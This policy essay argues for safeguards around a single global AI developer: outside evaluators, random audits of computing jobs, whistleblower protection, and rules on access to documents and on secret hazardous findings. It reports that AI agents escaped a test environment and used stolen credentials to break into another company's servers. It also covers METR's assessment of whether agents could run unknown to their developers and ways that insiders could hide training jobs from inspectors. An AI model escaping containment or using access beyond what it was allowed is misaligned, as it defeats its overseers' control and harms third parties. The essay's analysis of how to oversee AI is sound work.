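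Companies could withdraw even more easily from an earlier exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. It found that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. This is a sensible way to keep access, but readers cannot know which claims an evaluator with guaranteed access would have made.

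In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team's six researchers have company laptops and offices, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot block publication and can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms are a clear improvement on a right to remove anything non-public, though "model design" could still cover a great deal.

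Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that some have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR disclosed that one member of the autumn team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

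The more serious objection is that METR lacks authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR can only publish or leave. METR does have an advantage over most of the official inspectorates because the organization it examines does not pay it. It relies on donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier AI companies, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts free use of the companies' models for its research, and a company could withdraw that access.

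The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would extend outside auditing to six companies. The accord, signed in September, covered internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but set no dates. The companies have since agreed to some deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Safety teams, external auditors and a timetable for technical controls are due by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

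Under the voluntary commitments, each company would choose its own auditor, and no one has set a deadline for the audits. The commitments are still worth having because some companies have told outsiders very little. But a treaty that copied them would let the developer hire its own inspector and would not require the inspector to report before the next model was ready.

### Evaluating a sole developer

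METR's estimate for Anthropic also shows how much evaluators learn by comparing rival developers' models. When METR added other companies' models to its analysis, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Earlier measurements may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR could not determine which explanation was right, but the comparison revealed the uncertainty. An evaluator of a sole developer could compare a new model only with that developer's older ones, and might mistake a flaw they all shared for a normal feature of AI.

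Evaluators also need staff trained outside the developer, and few such people would exist after a long monopoly. The Inspection Panel's rules on employment would exclude most qualified candidates. Dropping these rules would be worse, since inspectors might be lenient toward a developer they hoped to work for. Members could instead pay for a separate institute where researchers study the developer's models and train smaller ones below the legal limit. Its staff would know enough to recognize a poor answer from the developer, though not everything the developer knew.

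In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) addresses a similar problem for a single project run by the US government. She proposes a specialized internal audit team and a second team, separate from the people managing the risks, that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Both would receive reports at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. These triggers are better than quarterly reports alone because reports would come more often when the work sped up. A board with binding authority could then refuse to let the project train a new model. But UNOPS had internal auditors too, so the plan would depend heavily on that board.

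An evaluator with several clients can survive losing one. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, covering models from several developers. METR wrote three of them without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone could download. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could keep working elsewhere and would be free to complain. An evaluator that worked only with a single global AI developer would have no purpose left if that developer shut it out.

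Having other clients does not guarantee an evaluator's independence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million, less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue. Andersen still approved Enron's misleading accounts, partly because Enron was so important to its Houston office. A treaty could protect evaluators more directly by fixing their budget for several years and having treaty members pay it without going through the developer. It could also give evaluators a right of access that the developer could not suspend.

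### Checking computing jobs at random

Even well-protected inspectors could not examine everything. Suppose a few people inside the developer are secretly training a model for their own use, which requires one large computing job a month. If inspectors check a random 10 percent of large jobs each month, they have a 90 percent chance of missing the hidden job in any one month and a 53 percent chance (0.9<sup>6</sup>) of missing it six months in a row. Their chance of catching the project within six months is therefore 47 percent.

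This calculation assumes that the log contains every large job, that the monthly samples are independent, and that inspectors recognize a hidden job when they see one. The table shows how the result changes if one of these assumptions fails or if inspectors check more jobs.

| Situation | Chance of catching the project in six months |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 47% |
| Inspectors recognize a hidden job only half the time | 26% |
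| Inspectors visit the same 10% of data centres every month, and the project stays at one site | 10% |
| The hidden jobs are missing from the log | 0% |
| All assumptions hold, and inspectors check 40% of jobs | 95% |

The log is the most obvious weakness, because the people hiding the project might be able to edit it. They could also split one large job into many small ones that inspectors do not count. Inspectors could compare the log with each data centre's electricity use and with records from the chips. A large gap would show that something was missing, but a small job might be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

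Samples can lose their independence without anyone intending it, for example if inspectors always visit the nearest sites to save on travel. Staff could also move a hidden job if they knew which sites the inspectors would pick. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample themselves, after the developer has handed over a log it can no longer change.

Inspectors would have trouble recognizing a job that trains a model to serve one person, because it might have the same label, size and software as an ordinary training run. They would need to read the code and search the training data, and finding a few suspicious examples among billions might take a long time. Random checks would work better alongside tips from employees, who may know which jobs look odd.

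A 47 percent chance of discovery would probably deter someone who wanted a slightly faster promotion, but it might not deter someone who expected to control the world's strongest AI within six months. If the project needed only one job, the chance of discovery would be 10 percent. Inspectors should therefore check all the very largest jobs, ideally before they start, and sample the rest at random.

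## Staff loyalty, independence oaths and whistleblowing

A few people might be able to hide a training job from inspectors, but hiding it from all their colleagues would be harder. Suppose 20 employees know enough to recognize the job, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 88 percent (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 2 percent, the combined chance falls to 33 percent. If only three employees know, because AI systems do most of the work, the chance of a report is 27 percent without that fear and 6 percent with it. These figures are rough because real colleagues influence one another, but rules on loyalty and retaliation could make a large difference.

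### What international civil servants promise

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the secretary-general and the staff to "seek or receive instructions from any government" or from any other outside authority. It also obliges member states not to try to influence them. New staff promise in writing to work loyally, discreetly and conscientiously, and to act only in the UN's interests. Other international organizations have similar rules. A global AI developer would presumably copy them, since no member would want another member's government to direct the engineers.

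This promise protects the organization from outsiders, but it is less useful when the danger comes from the executive head. UN staff work under the authority of the secretary-general, who decides from day to day what the UN's interests are. The common standards of conduct for UN organizations let staff ask for a doubtful instruction in writing and challenge it, but the challenge "should not delay carrying out the instruction". Staff should refuse only if an instruction is manifestly inconsistent with their official functions or threatens somebody's safety. At an AI developer, an order to copy model weights to another data centre might be routine maintenance or the first step of a theft, and the engineer who received it might be unable to tell which.

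Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second secretary-general, gave the best-known account of the ideal of a neutral international official in a lecture at Oxford in May 1961. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted to replace him with three officials, one each from the Western, communist and non-aligned countries, because he thought no person could be neutral. Hammarskjöld answered that officials may have sympathies but must know what these are and keep them out of their work. He said that when governments gave vague instructions, officials should rely on the UN Charter and the law. He considered neutrality ultimately a question of integrity, in the sense of "respect for law and respect for truth", and thought an official whose integrity led to conflict with a government was still neutral.

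On this view, staff owe loyalty first to the law and then to their superiors. But Hammarskjöld was mostly defending his own freedom to act, and the lecture offers less to a junior official who thinks the secretary-general is breaking the Charter. A treaty for a global AI developer could be more specific. Staff could swear loyalty to the treaty, and for a short list of irreversible acts, such as releasing model weights, a written objection from two or three qualified employees could suspend the order until inspectors reviewed it. Some objections would be mistaken or petty, so the suspension should last days rather than months.

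### The American loyalty investigations

Article 100 came under strain within a few years. In 1949 Trygve Lie, Hammarskjöld's predecessor, secretly agreed to let the US State Department tell him which American staff and applicants it suspected of communism. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned American staff in New York. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and Lie dismissed them. In January 1953 President Truman ordered background checks on all Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to. Lie let the FBI take fingerprints and conduct interviews inside the UN building, until Hammarskjöld made the agents leave later that year.

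Twenty-one of the dismissed staff appealed to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, a court that hears disputes between the organization and its employees. Staff tribunals exist because immunity keeps such disputes out of national courts. In 1953 the tribunal found for 11 of them. It ordered the UN to reinstate four, but Hammarskjöld used his right to pay them instead. The awards came to about $180,000, and the United States wanted the General Assembly to refuse to pay them.

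The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to pay compensation that the UN Administrative Tribunal had awarded to staff. In its *Effect of Awards* opinion of July 1954, the Court advised by nine votes to three that it could not, and the UN then paid. The Court reasoned that the Assembly had set up the tribunal as a real court whose judgments bound the UN, and that leaving staff without a judicial remedy would hardly fit the Charter's aim of promoting justice.

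The staff won their case, but the tribunal got them money rather than their jobs back. The American loyalty checks continued until the 1980s, when a federal court found the programme unconstitutional. By then the United States, the UN's most powerful member, had influenced who could work there for more than 30 years without formally breaking its promise not to give staff instructions.

An AI developer would have a better reason for such checks, because spies would want its model weights. But if the United States alone issued the security clearances, it could keep out anyone who seemed too independent, and would not have to explain why. Officials from several member states could issue the clearances jointly instead, and a rejected applicant could appeal to judges who were allowed to see the secret evidence.

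### Seconded staff

A government that seconds an official lends them to an organization for a fixed period and expects them back. This is a sensible way to borrow scarce experts, but an official who will soon depend on the government again has a reason to please it.

During the Cold War nearly all Soviet staff at the UN were on secondment, and many had to hand part of their UN salaries to their government. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet under-secretary-general who spied for the CIA before defecting in 1978, later described taking orders from Moscow while in office. Vladimir Yakimetz, another Soviet official, asked for asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN let his contract run out at the end of that year, although his superiors wanted to keep him. A UN tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to overturn it.

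China also rotated its nationals through the UN. In 1990 the tribunal ruled for three Chinese translators whom the UN had let go because their government wanted them back. A later conflict of loyalty did not depend on a formal secondment. Wu Hongbo, a former Chinese diplomat, led the UN's economic and social department until 2017. Apparently seeing no conflict with his UN oath, or not minding one, he later told Chinese state television that he had ordered UN security officers to remove a Uyghur activist from a meeting, and that a Chinese official could not compromise on matters of national sovereignty.

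Under Forethought's plan, the engineers would work for private contractors, which would add the risk that they favour their companies as well as their governments. A treaty could require key staff to join the developer directly and forbid their governments or former companies to pay them or promise them a job. The developer would lose some good people under these rules. The rules also would not stop a government from threatening staff members' relatives at home, so no single country's nationals should control the model weights or the security logs.

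### A whistleblower's path through the UN

UN staff have a duty to report misconduct, and since 2005 the UN has had a policy to protect those who do. Under the current version, from 2017, a case goes through these steps:

1. **Report.** An employee reports misconduct to a manager or to OIOS, the UN's internal oversight office, with enough information to support a reasonable belief.
2. **Preliminary review.** An employee who then suffers retaliation can complain to the UN's Ethics Office. The office has 30 days to decide whether the policy covers the original report and whether the report seems to have contributed to the bad treatment.
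3. **Investigation and protection.** If so, OIOS investigates and aims to finish within 120 days. In the meantime the Ethics Office can recommend that the secretary-general suspend a dismissal, move the complainant to another post or grant paid leave. Management has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted in the same way without the report.
4. **Tribunal.** If management does too little, the complainant can go to the UN Dispute Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Tribunal in 2009, and then to an appeals tribunal.
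5. **Remedy.** The judges can cancel a dismissal, but must also name a sum that the UN may pay instead. Compensation is normally limited to two years' salary, and the judges cannot award punitive damages.

The burden of proof in the third step favours employees, but the remedy is less favourable because the UN can always pay compensation instead of reinstating someone. Two years' salary would be a trivial expense for an AI developer with large revenues. The developer's treaty could require reinstatement for safety and security staff who win their cases, though they might then have to work for the managers they had accused.

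The UN also protects some people who report to outsiders, such as a journalist or a government. The report must be necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or a violation of national or international law. The employee may not accept payment for it. Finally, one of three things must have made the internal route unusable:

- The employee has grounds to fear retaliation from the people who would receive the report.
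- Those people would probably hide or destroy the evidence.
- The employee has already reported the matter internally, and the UN has failed to give a written update within six months.

These conditions are reasonable for reporting fraud in a building contract, but a six-month wait is far too long at an AI developer. It is at least twice the wait that Amodei proposes. An employee could go outside sooner by citing retaliation or lost evidence, but would risk the Ethics Office later disagreeing. A treaty could shorten the wait to a few days for imminent danger and name the people who may receive such a report, such as the chief inspector and a few assembly members with security clearances. Employees could then report the danger promptly without going to the press.

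In 2018 the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews organizations across the UN system, published a study of their whistleblower policies. None of the policies it assessed met all its criteria for good practice. Its staff survey found that many people who had seen misconduct had not reported it, often because they feared retaliation or doubted that anyone would act. The inspectors recommended that every organization create a separate route for complaints against its executive head.

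### Three cases

James Wasserstrom supervised publicly owned companies for the UN mission in Kosovo. In 2007 he reported that senior UN officials might be taking bribes connected to a planned power plant. The mission soon closed his office. UN police stopped him at the border, took his passport and searched his home. The mission also put up posters with his picture to keep him out of its buildings.

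The Ethics Office at first thought this looked like retaliation, but accepted OIOS's later finding that it was not. In 2012 a judge of the Dispute Tribunal found that the office should have questioned that finding. The next year the judge awarded $50,000 in damages and $15,000 in costs to Wasserstrom, who had asked for more than $3 million. In 2014 the Appeals Tribunal took away the damages, holding that the Ethics Office only makes recommendations, which judges cannot review. Few colleagues who watched the case would have thought reporting was worth the trouble. The current policy lets staff challenge what management does after an Ethics Office recommendation, but still not the recommendation itself.

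Another problem arises when a complaint is against the head of the organization, as it was with Francis Gurry, who led the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO) from 2008 to 2020. In April 2014 James Pooley, one of Gurry's deputies, accused him of involvement in secretly collecting DNA from staff to find the author of anonymous letters, and of steering a contract to an acquaintance's company. Gurry denied wrongdoing, and a month later the member states confirmed him for a second term.

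WIPO's own investigators worked under Gurry, so the case went to OIOS, which reported in 2016. OIOS found no proof that he had taken part in collecting the DNA, but it found that he had influenced the contract and that his conduct might fall short of WIPO's standards. Most member states saw only a redacted report, and they closed the case without disciplining him. An outside investigator was not enough, because the power to act belonged to governments that had just reappointed him. A treaty for an AI developer could send complaints against the head straight to the inspectorate and require the council to vote on the full findings by a fixed date.

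The third case concerns inspectors who disagreed with their own organization. In April 2018 an attack killed more than 40 people in the rebel-held Syrian town of Douma. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reported in March 2019 that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In May an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, one of its inspectors, leaked. He thought it more likely that someone had placed two gas cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. This would have pointed to the rebels rather than the Syrian government, because only the government had an air force. A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, had complained in a June 2018 email that a draft report misrepresented the evidence, and WikiLeaks later published the email.

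The two men said that they had done much of the early work and that managers had then pushed their findings aside. The OPCW replied that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and that Whelan had left before most of the analysis. Its inquiry found in February 2020 that both had broken confidentiality rules. The director-general, Fernando Arias, denied that they were whistleblowers and called them people "who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

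Russia and Syria used the leaks to argue that the attack was staged, and Russia arranged for Henderson to speak by video at an informal Security Council meeting. Western governments treated the dissent largely as part of Russia's campaign. In October 2020 they blocked Bustani, the former OPCW head whom the United States had removed, from speaking to the Council in support of the dissenters. In 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, and it identified 43 people who had died. The evidence now favours the official conclusion, but it does not show whether managers handled the disagreement fairly in 2018.

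A global AI developer would face similar disputes, because safety tests often allow more than one reading. A hostile government could use a leaked doubt as an excuse to leave the treaty, and the developer's head could use that risk to portray every dissenter as a foreign agent. The developer could reduce both dangers by attaching signed dissents, with a reply from the majority, to its safety reports to the council. Delegates would then read both the objection and the reply before making a decision. Reports might become longer and more quarrelsome, but an objection that had already received a proper answer would be less useful as propaganda.

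### The dismissals at OpenAI

The AI company OpenAI has had a comparable dispute over safety staff and outsiders. In July 2026 it revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate. About a month after METR reported in late August, OpenAI fired three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical contact and that Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

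OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

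The three published their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking to the press and believe they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required.

- **Korbak** says he was told, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter explains that internal policies for the investigation were still being written while he worked on it.
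- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** says the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

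Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Staff who discuss safety problems with an outside expert have good reason to protect those conversations, but a company that guards dangerous technology also has good reason to worry about staff sending self-deleting messages to outsiders. OpenAI made the accusation, investigated it and decided the penalty, so neither side can cite an independent finding.

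The dismissals may have discouraged other employees even if they were justified. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal one month leads to dismissal the next, employees can't tell what is allowed. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. This would also help OpenAI, because it could point to the rule an employee had broken. A global AI developer should have such rules from the start. It could also let an independent panel review the dismissal of safety staff within a week or two, suspending their access to sensitive systems in the meantime but continuing to pay them.

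Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on October 29, asking what the three had shared and with whom, and asking the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. As Constantin describes it, the letter also raised an earlier warning. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives had replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is accurate, the employees used the proper channel and it made little difference. Protection from retaliation would not have helped, because they lacked someone with the power to act on the warning.

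### Whistleblower laws for AI companies

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many feared AI risks involve conduct that is still legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

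Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal when they wrote in August 2026.

California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the danger breaks no other law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An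 engineer who found a hidden training job while maintaining a data centre might not qualify.

The EU's whistleblower rules cover contractors and former staff as well as current employees. They protect people who go public if the authorities have not acted within about three months of a report, or without waiting if the public is in imminent danger. The rules cover breaches of EU law, but not every serious risk.

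A global AI developer with immunity could probably ignore all of these laws, so its treaty would need to include its own whistleblower protections. The treaty could easily combine the best parts of the existing rules: California's protection for reporting dangers that break no law, the EU's wide range of protected people, and the UN's requirement that management prove it did not retaliate. Contractors' employees should have the same rights as permanent staff, because they would do most of the work under a plan like Forethought's.

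### Only one possible employer

Today a safety researcher who loses one job can usually find another in the field. Before OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni at Apollo Research, an evaluator he helped found, according to their letter. If there were only one frontier developer, anyone it dismissed would lose access to the most advanced work. Its employees would therefore have much more to lose by objecting than OpenAI researchers do now.

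MAGIC's prison terms for breaking secrecy and its ban on similar work after leaving would make whistleblowing even riskier. Hausenloy and colleagues make no exception for someone who reports a danger. They cite nuclear facilities as a precedent for monitoring employees' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Such monitoring could catch a spy, but it would also show managers which employees were talking to an inspector.

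Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can be kept. The American programme, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Yet its strict secrecy did not stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs from passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and it helped keep objectors from being heard. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left on grounds of conscience in late 1944, obeyed an instruction not to tell his colleagues why. Seventy scientists signed a petition in July 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms, but it never reached President Truman.

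Some secrecy would still be necessary, because a departing scientist could take knowledge worth billions to an illegal project. The treaty could reduce the burden this places on honest dissenters. Secrecy agreements should not cover reports to the inspectorate, and inspectors should be able to meet any employee without telling management. Member states could pay former staff a salary for as long as they are barred from similar work, whatever their reason for leaving, so that nobody would gain by inventing a complaint. Former staff could also work for the inspectorate or a separate research institute. These guarantees would cost very little compared with the developer's computing budget, but they would have to be in the treaty before the first scientist signed a contract.

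## Public access to documents and secrecy about hazardous capabilities

Many countries let people request government records, and some international organizations have similar rules. If anyone could request a safety report from a global AI developer, its employees would have less reason to leak one. The developer would hold many records that the public should see, and a few that could help someone cause enormous harm. Deciding who sorts them is difficult because the developer would know the most about each record but also have the most to hide.

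### How the EU decides a request

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) gives every EU citizen and resident a right to documents that the Parliament, the Council or the Commission holds. Applicants do not have to explain why they want them. A request can go through four stages:

1. **Request.** The institution has 15 working days to release the document or give reasons for refusing. It can take another 15 in exceptional cases.
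2. **Exceptions.** Officials ask whether release would harm an interest on a fixed list. If it would undermine public security, defence, international relations, economic policy or somebody's privacy, they must refuse. If it would undermine commercial interests, legal advice or an inspection, they must refuse unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". The same override applies to internal discussions, which officials can withhold only if release would seriously undermine the institution's decision-making. They must still release any part of the document that no exception covers.
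3. **Second application.** A disappointed applicant can ask the institution to reconsider, with the same deadlines. Silence counts as a refusal.
4. **Outside review.** The applicant can then complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticize the institution but not compel it, or sue in the EU's General Court, which can annul the refusal.

The security exceptions in the EU's rules on public access to documents would matter most at an AI developer, and they are the hardest to challenge. No public interest can override them. José María Sison, a Filipino communist leader, wanted to know why the EU had put him on a terrorist list. In a ruling summarised by the civil liberties group Statewatch, the Court of Justice held that the Council had "a wide discretion" to decide whether release would harm security. An AI developer could plausibly claim that releasing almost any record about a frontier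 model would harm security, so under the EU's rules it could withhold most of the important ones.

Where the public-interest override exists, it rarely helps applicants. Wyatt criticizes how the courts have interpreted it in *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*. Judges generally want a specific reason why the public needs a particular document, which applicants find hard to give when they have not read the document.

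### Von der Leyen's messages

In April 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had been exchanging texts with Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, before the EU's largest vaccine contract. The journalist Alexander Fanta requested the messages the next month. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had handled his request badly, but could not make anyone search von der Leyen's phone. Matina Stevi of the *New York Times* also requested the messages in May 2022. After six months the Commission said in its final answer that it had no such documents.

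EU courts presume that an institution is telling the truth when it denies having a document. In *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court explained that an applicant can overcome this presumption with relevant and consistent evidence that the document once existed. Stevi had interviewed Bourla, who told her that he and von der Leyen had exchanged text messages. The Commission therefore had to explain plausibly why it could not find them. Its lawyers could not tell the judges where staff had looked, whether they had checked von der Leyen's phone or whether anyone had asked her. On May 14, 2025, the court annulled the Commission's refusal to grant access.

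Eccles (2025) reported that the Commission let the deadline for an appeal pass. In July it told the newspaper that the messages no longer existed. According to Heise's *Pfizergate*, von der Leyen's head of cabinet, Björn Seibert, had read them in the summer of 2021, after Fanta's request. He decided that they only arranged phone calls, and he did not save them. Von der Leyen then changed phones several times, and the messages were gone by July 2023 at the latest.

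The *New York Times* therefore won its case but received no messages. Seibert may have been right about the messages, but nobody can check, and he worked for the person who sent them. The court did not decide whether the Commission should have kept them. Verfassungsblog's *Text Messages, Transparency, and the Rule of Law* (2025) describes the case as a missed chance to update the interpretation of the rules.

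A right to see records is worth little if senior officials can decide which ones to keep. An AI treaty could require the developer to copy all work messages, including instructions to AI assistants, into an archive that nobody in management can edit. An archivist outside the head's office should search the archive when someone requests records.

### The World Bank and the chemical weapons inspectors

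No court can order the World Bank to release documents. Since 2010, however, the Bank has disclosed any information it holds unless one of ten exceptions applies, according to the World Bank's *Access to Information*. The exceptions include security, internal deliberations and information that member countries supply in confidence. People can appeal a refusal by arguing that the Bank broke its own policy or, for a few of the exceptions, that the public interest should prevail, according to the World Bank's *Appeals*.

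Three outside experts hear final appeals about breaches of the World Bank's access policy. In the policy's first five years, they heard three appeals and agreed with the Bank's internal committee in two, according to *World Bank Notes Fifth Anniversary of Access Policy* (2015). The Bank counted 100 appeals of all kinds between 2010 and June 2025, or fewer than seven a year. An AI treaty could usefully copy the use of outside experts, but they would need the power to see every document in dispute.

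The chemical weapons organization, the OPCW, treats confidentiality as the default because its inspectors visit factories whose owners worry about trade secrets. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and inspectors take away as little of it as they can. A government may also point out equipment or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly protects what its nuclear inspectors learn.

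These rules protect the inspected party from the inspector. That suits their purpose, since few governments would admit inspectors who might pass on industrial secrets. But a global AI developer that copied them could keep its inspectors out of a laboratory by claiming that it was sensitive and had nothing to do with their visit. The treaty should restrict what inspectors may tell others, not what they may see.

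### Findings that help attackers

The case for secrecy is strongest when a finding is short, easy to copy and much quicker to use than to defend against. Someone who publishes a method for making a disease more contagious cannot take it back, and a vaccine might take months or years. The public could do almost nothing useful with the method in the meantime. AI increases the danger because a capable model might help someone follow instructions they could not have followed alone. A developer with the world's strongest AI would probably make such discoveries before anyone else, and more often, so a rule of full openness would require it to publish research that others could use to make weapons.

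Governments faced this problem with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it by 2011. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

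The board wanted the full methods shared privately with scientists and health officials who needed them, but no government had a working system for deciding who they were. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012, attended mostly by flu researchers, favoured publishing everything after a delay. In March the American board read revised versions and changed its mind, voting for publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to six for Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clearer that his airborne virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it from one another. The journals had published both papers by the end of June.

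We still cannot tell whether the board was right the second time. Nobody has reported a misuse of either paper, but one misuse in the next 50 years could outweigh all the benefits. The board failed to restrict the details largely because of timing. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011, and nobody had drawn up a list of people who should get the full methods. Before research begins, a global AI developer should draw up such a list and decide who will judge dangerous results.

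### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

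Secrecy has a good justification here because the world replaces its encryption slowly. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what is wrong with current encryption, don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027. Anyone who learned how to break current encryption before then might be able to read or forge messages that most people still assume are secure.

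The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, agrees that discoveries threatening systems in use need careful disclosure. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. She also thinks nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause might only let someone hostile make the discovery first.

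Under a monopoly, legal rivals could no longer make the same discovery with an equally strong model. The danger of losing a race would therefore shrink, although secret projects and gifted mathematicians could still make the discovery. But fewer independent people would be looking for flaws, so a serious weakness might go unnoticed for years if the developer stopped looking.

Secrecy also left the public unable to judge how worried to be. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) points out that the companies named no algorithm. On December 2, three federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice. Both statements could be true of a serious flaw that is hard to exploit, but readers could not find out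 whether this was such a flaw. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets.

Outsiders could do much more to check an earlier set of results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK ran in a few hours, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone could confirm such an attack by running the code.

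A developer that has found a way to break a cipher could sometimes prove it without revealing the method. Outsiders could generate a new encryption key and challenge the developer to break it, and success would show that the weakness was real. A public test would also tell attackers which cipher to study, so inspectors would usually have to run the test in private and publish only their conclusion.

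### Secrets that protect the organization

Organizations also classify documents to avoid embarrassment. In April 1947 an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had just taken over the American bomb programme, wrote a memo asking staff to keep secret any document about medical experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Doctors working for the programme had injected patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them. The memo stayed secret until the 1990s.

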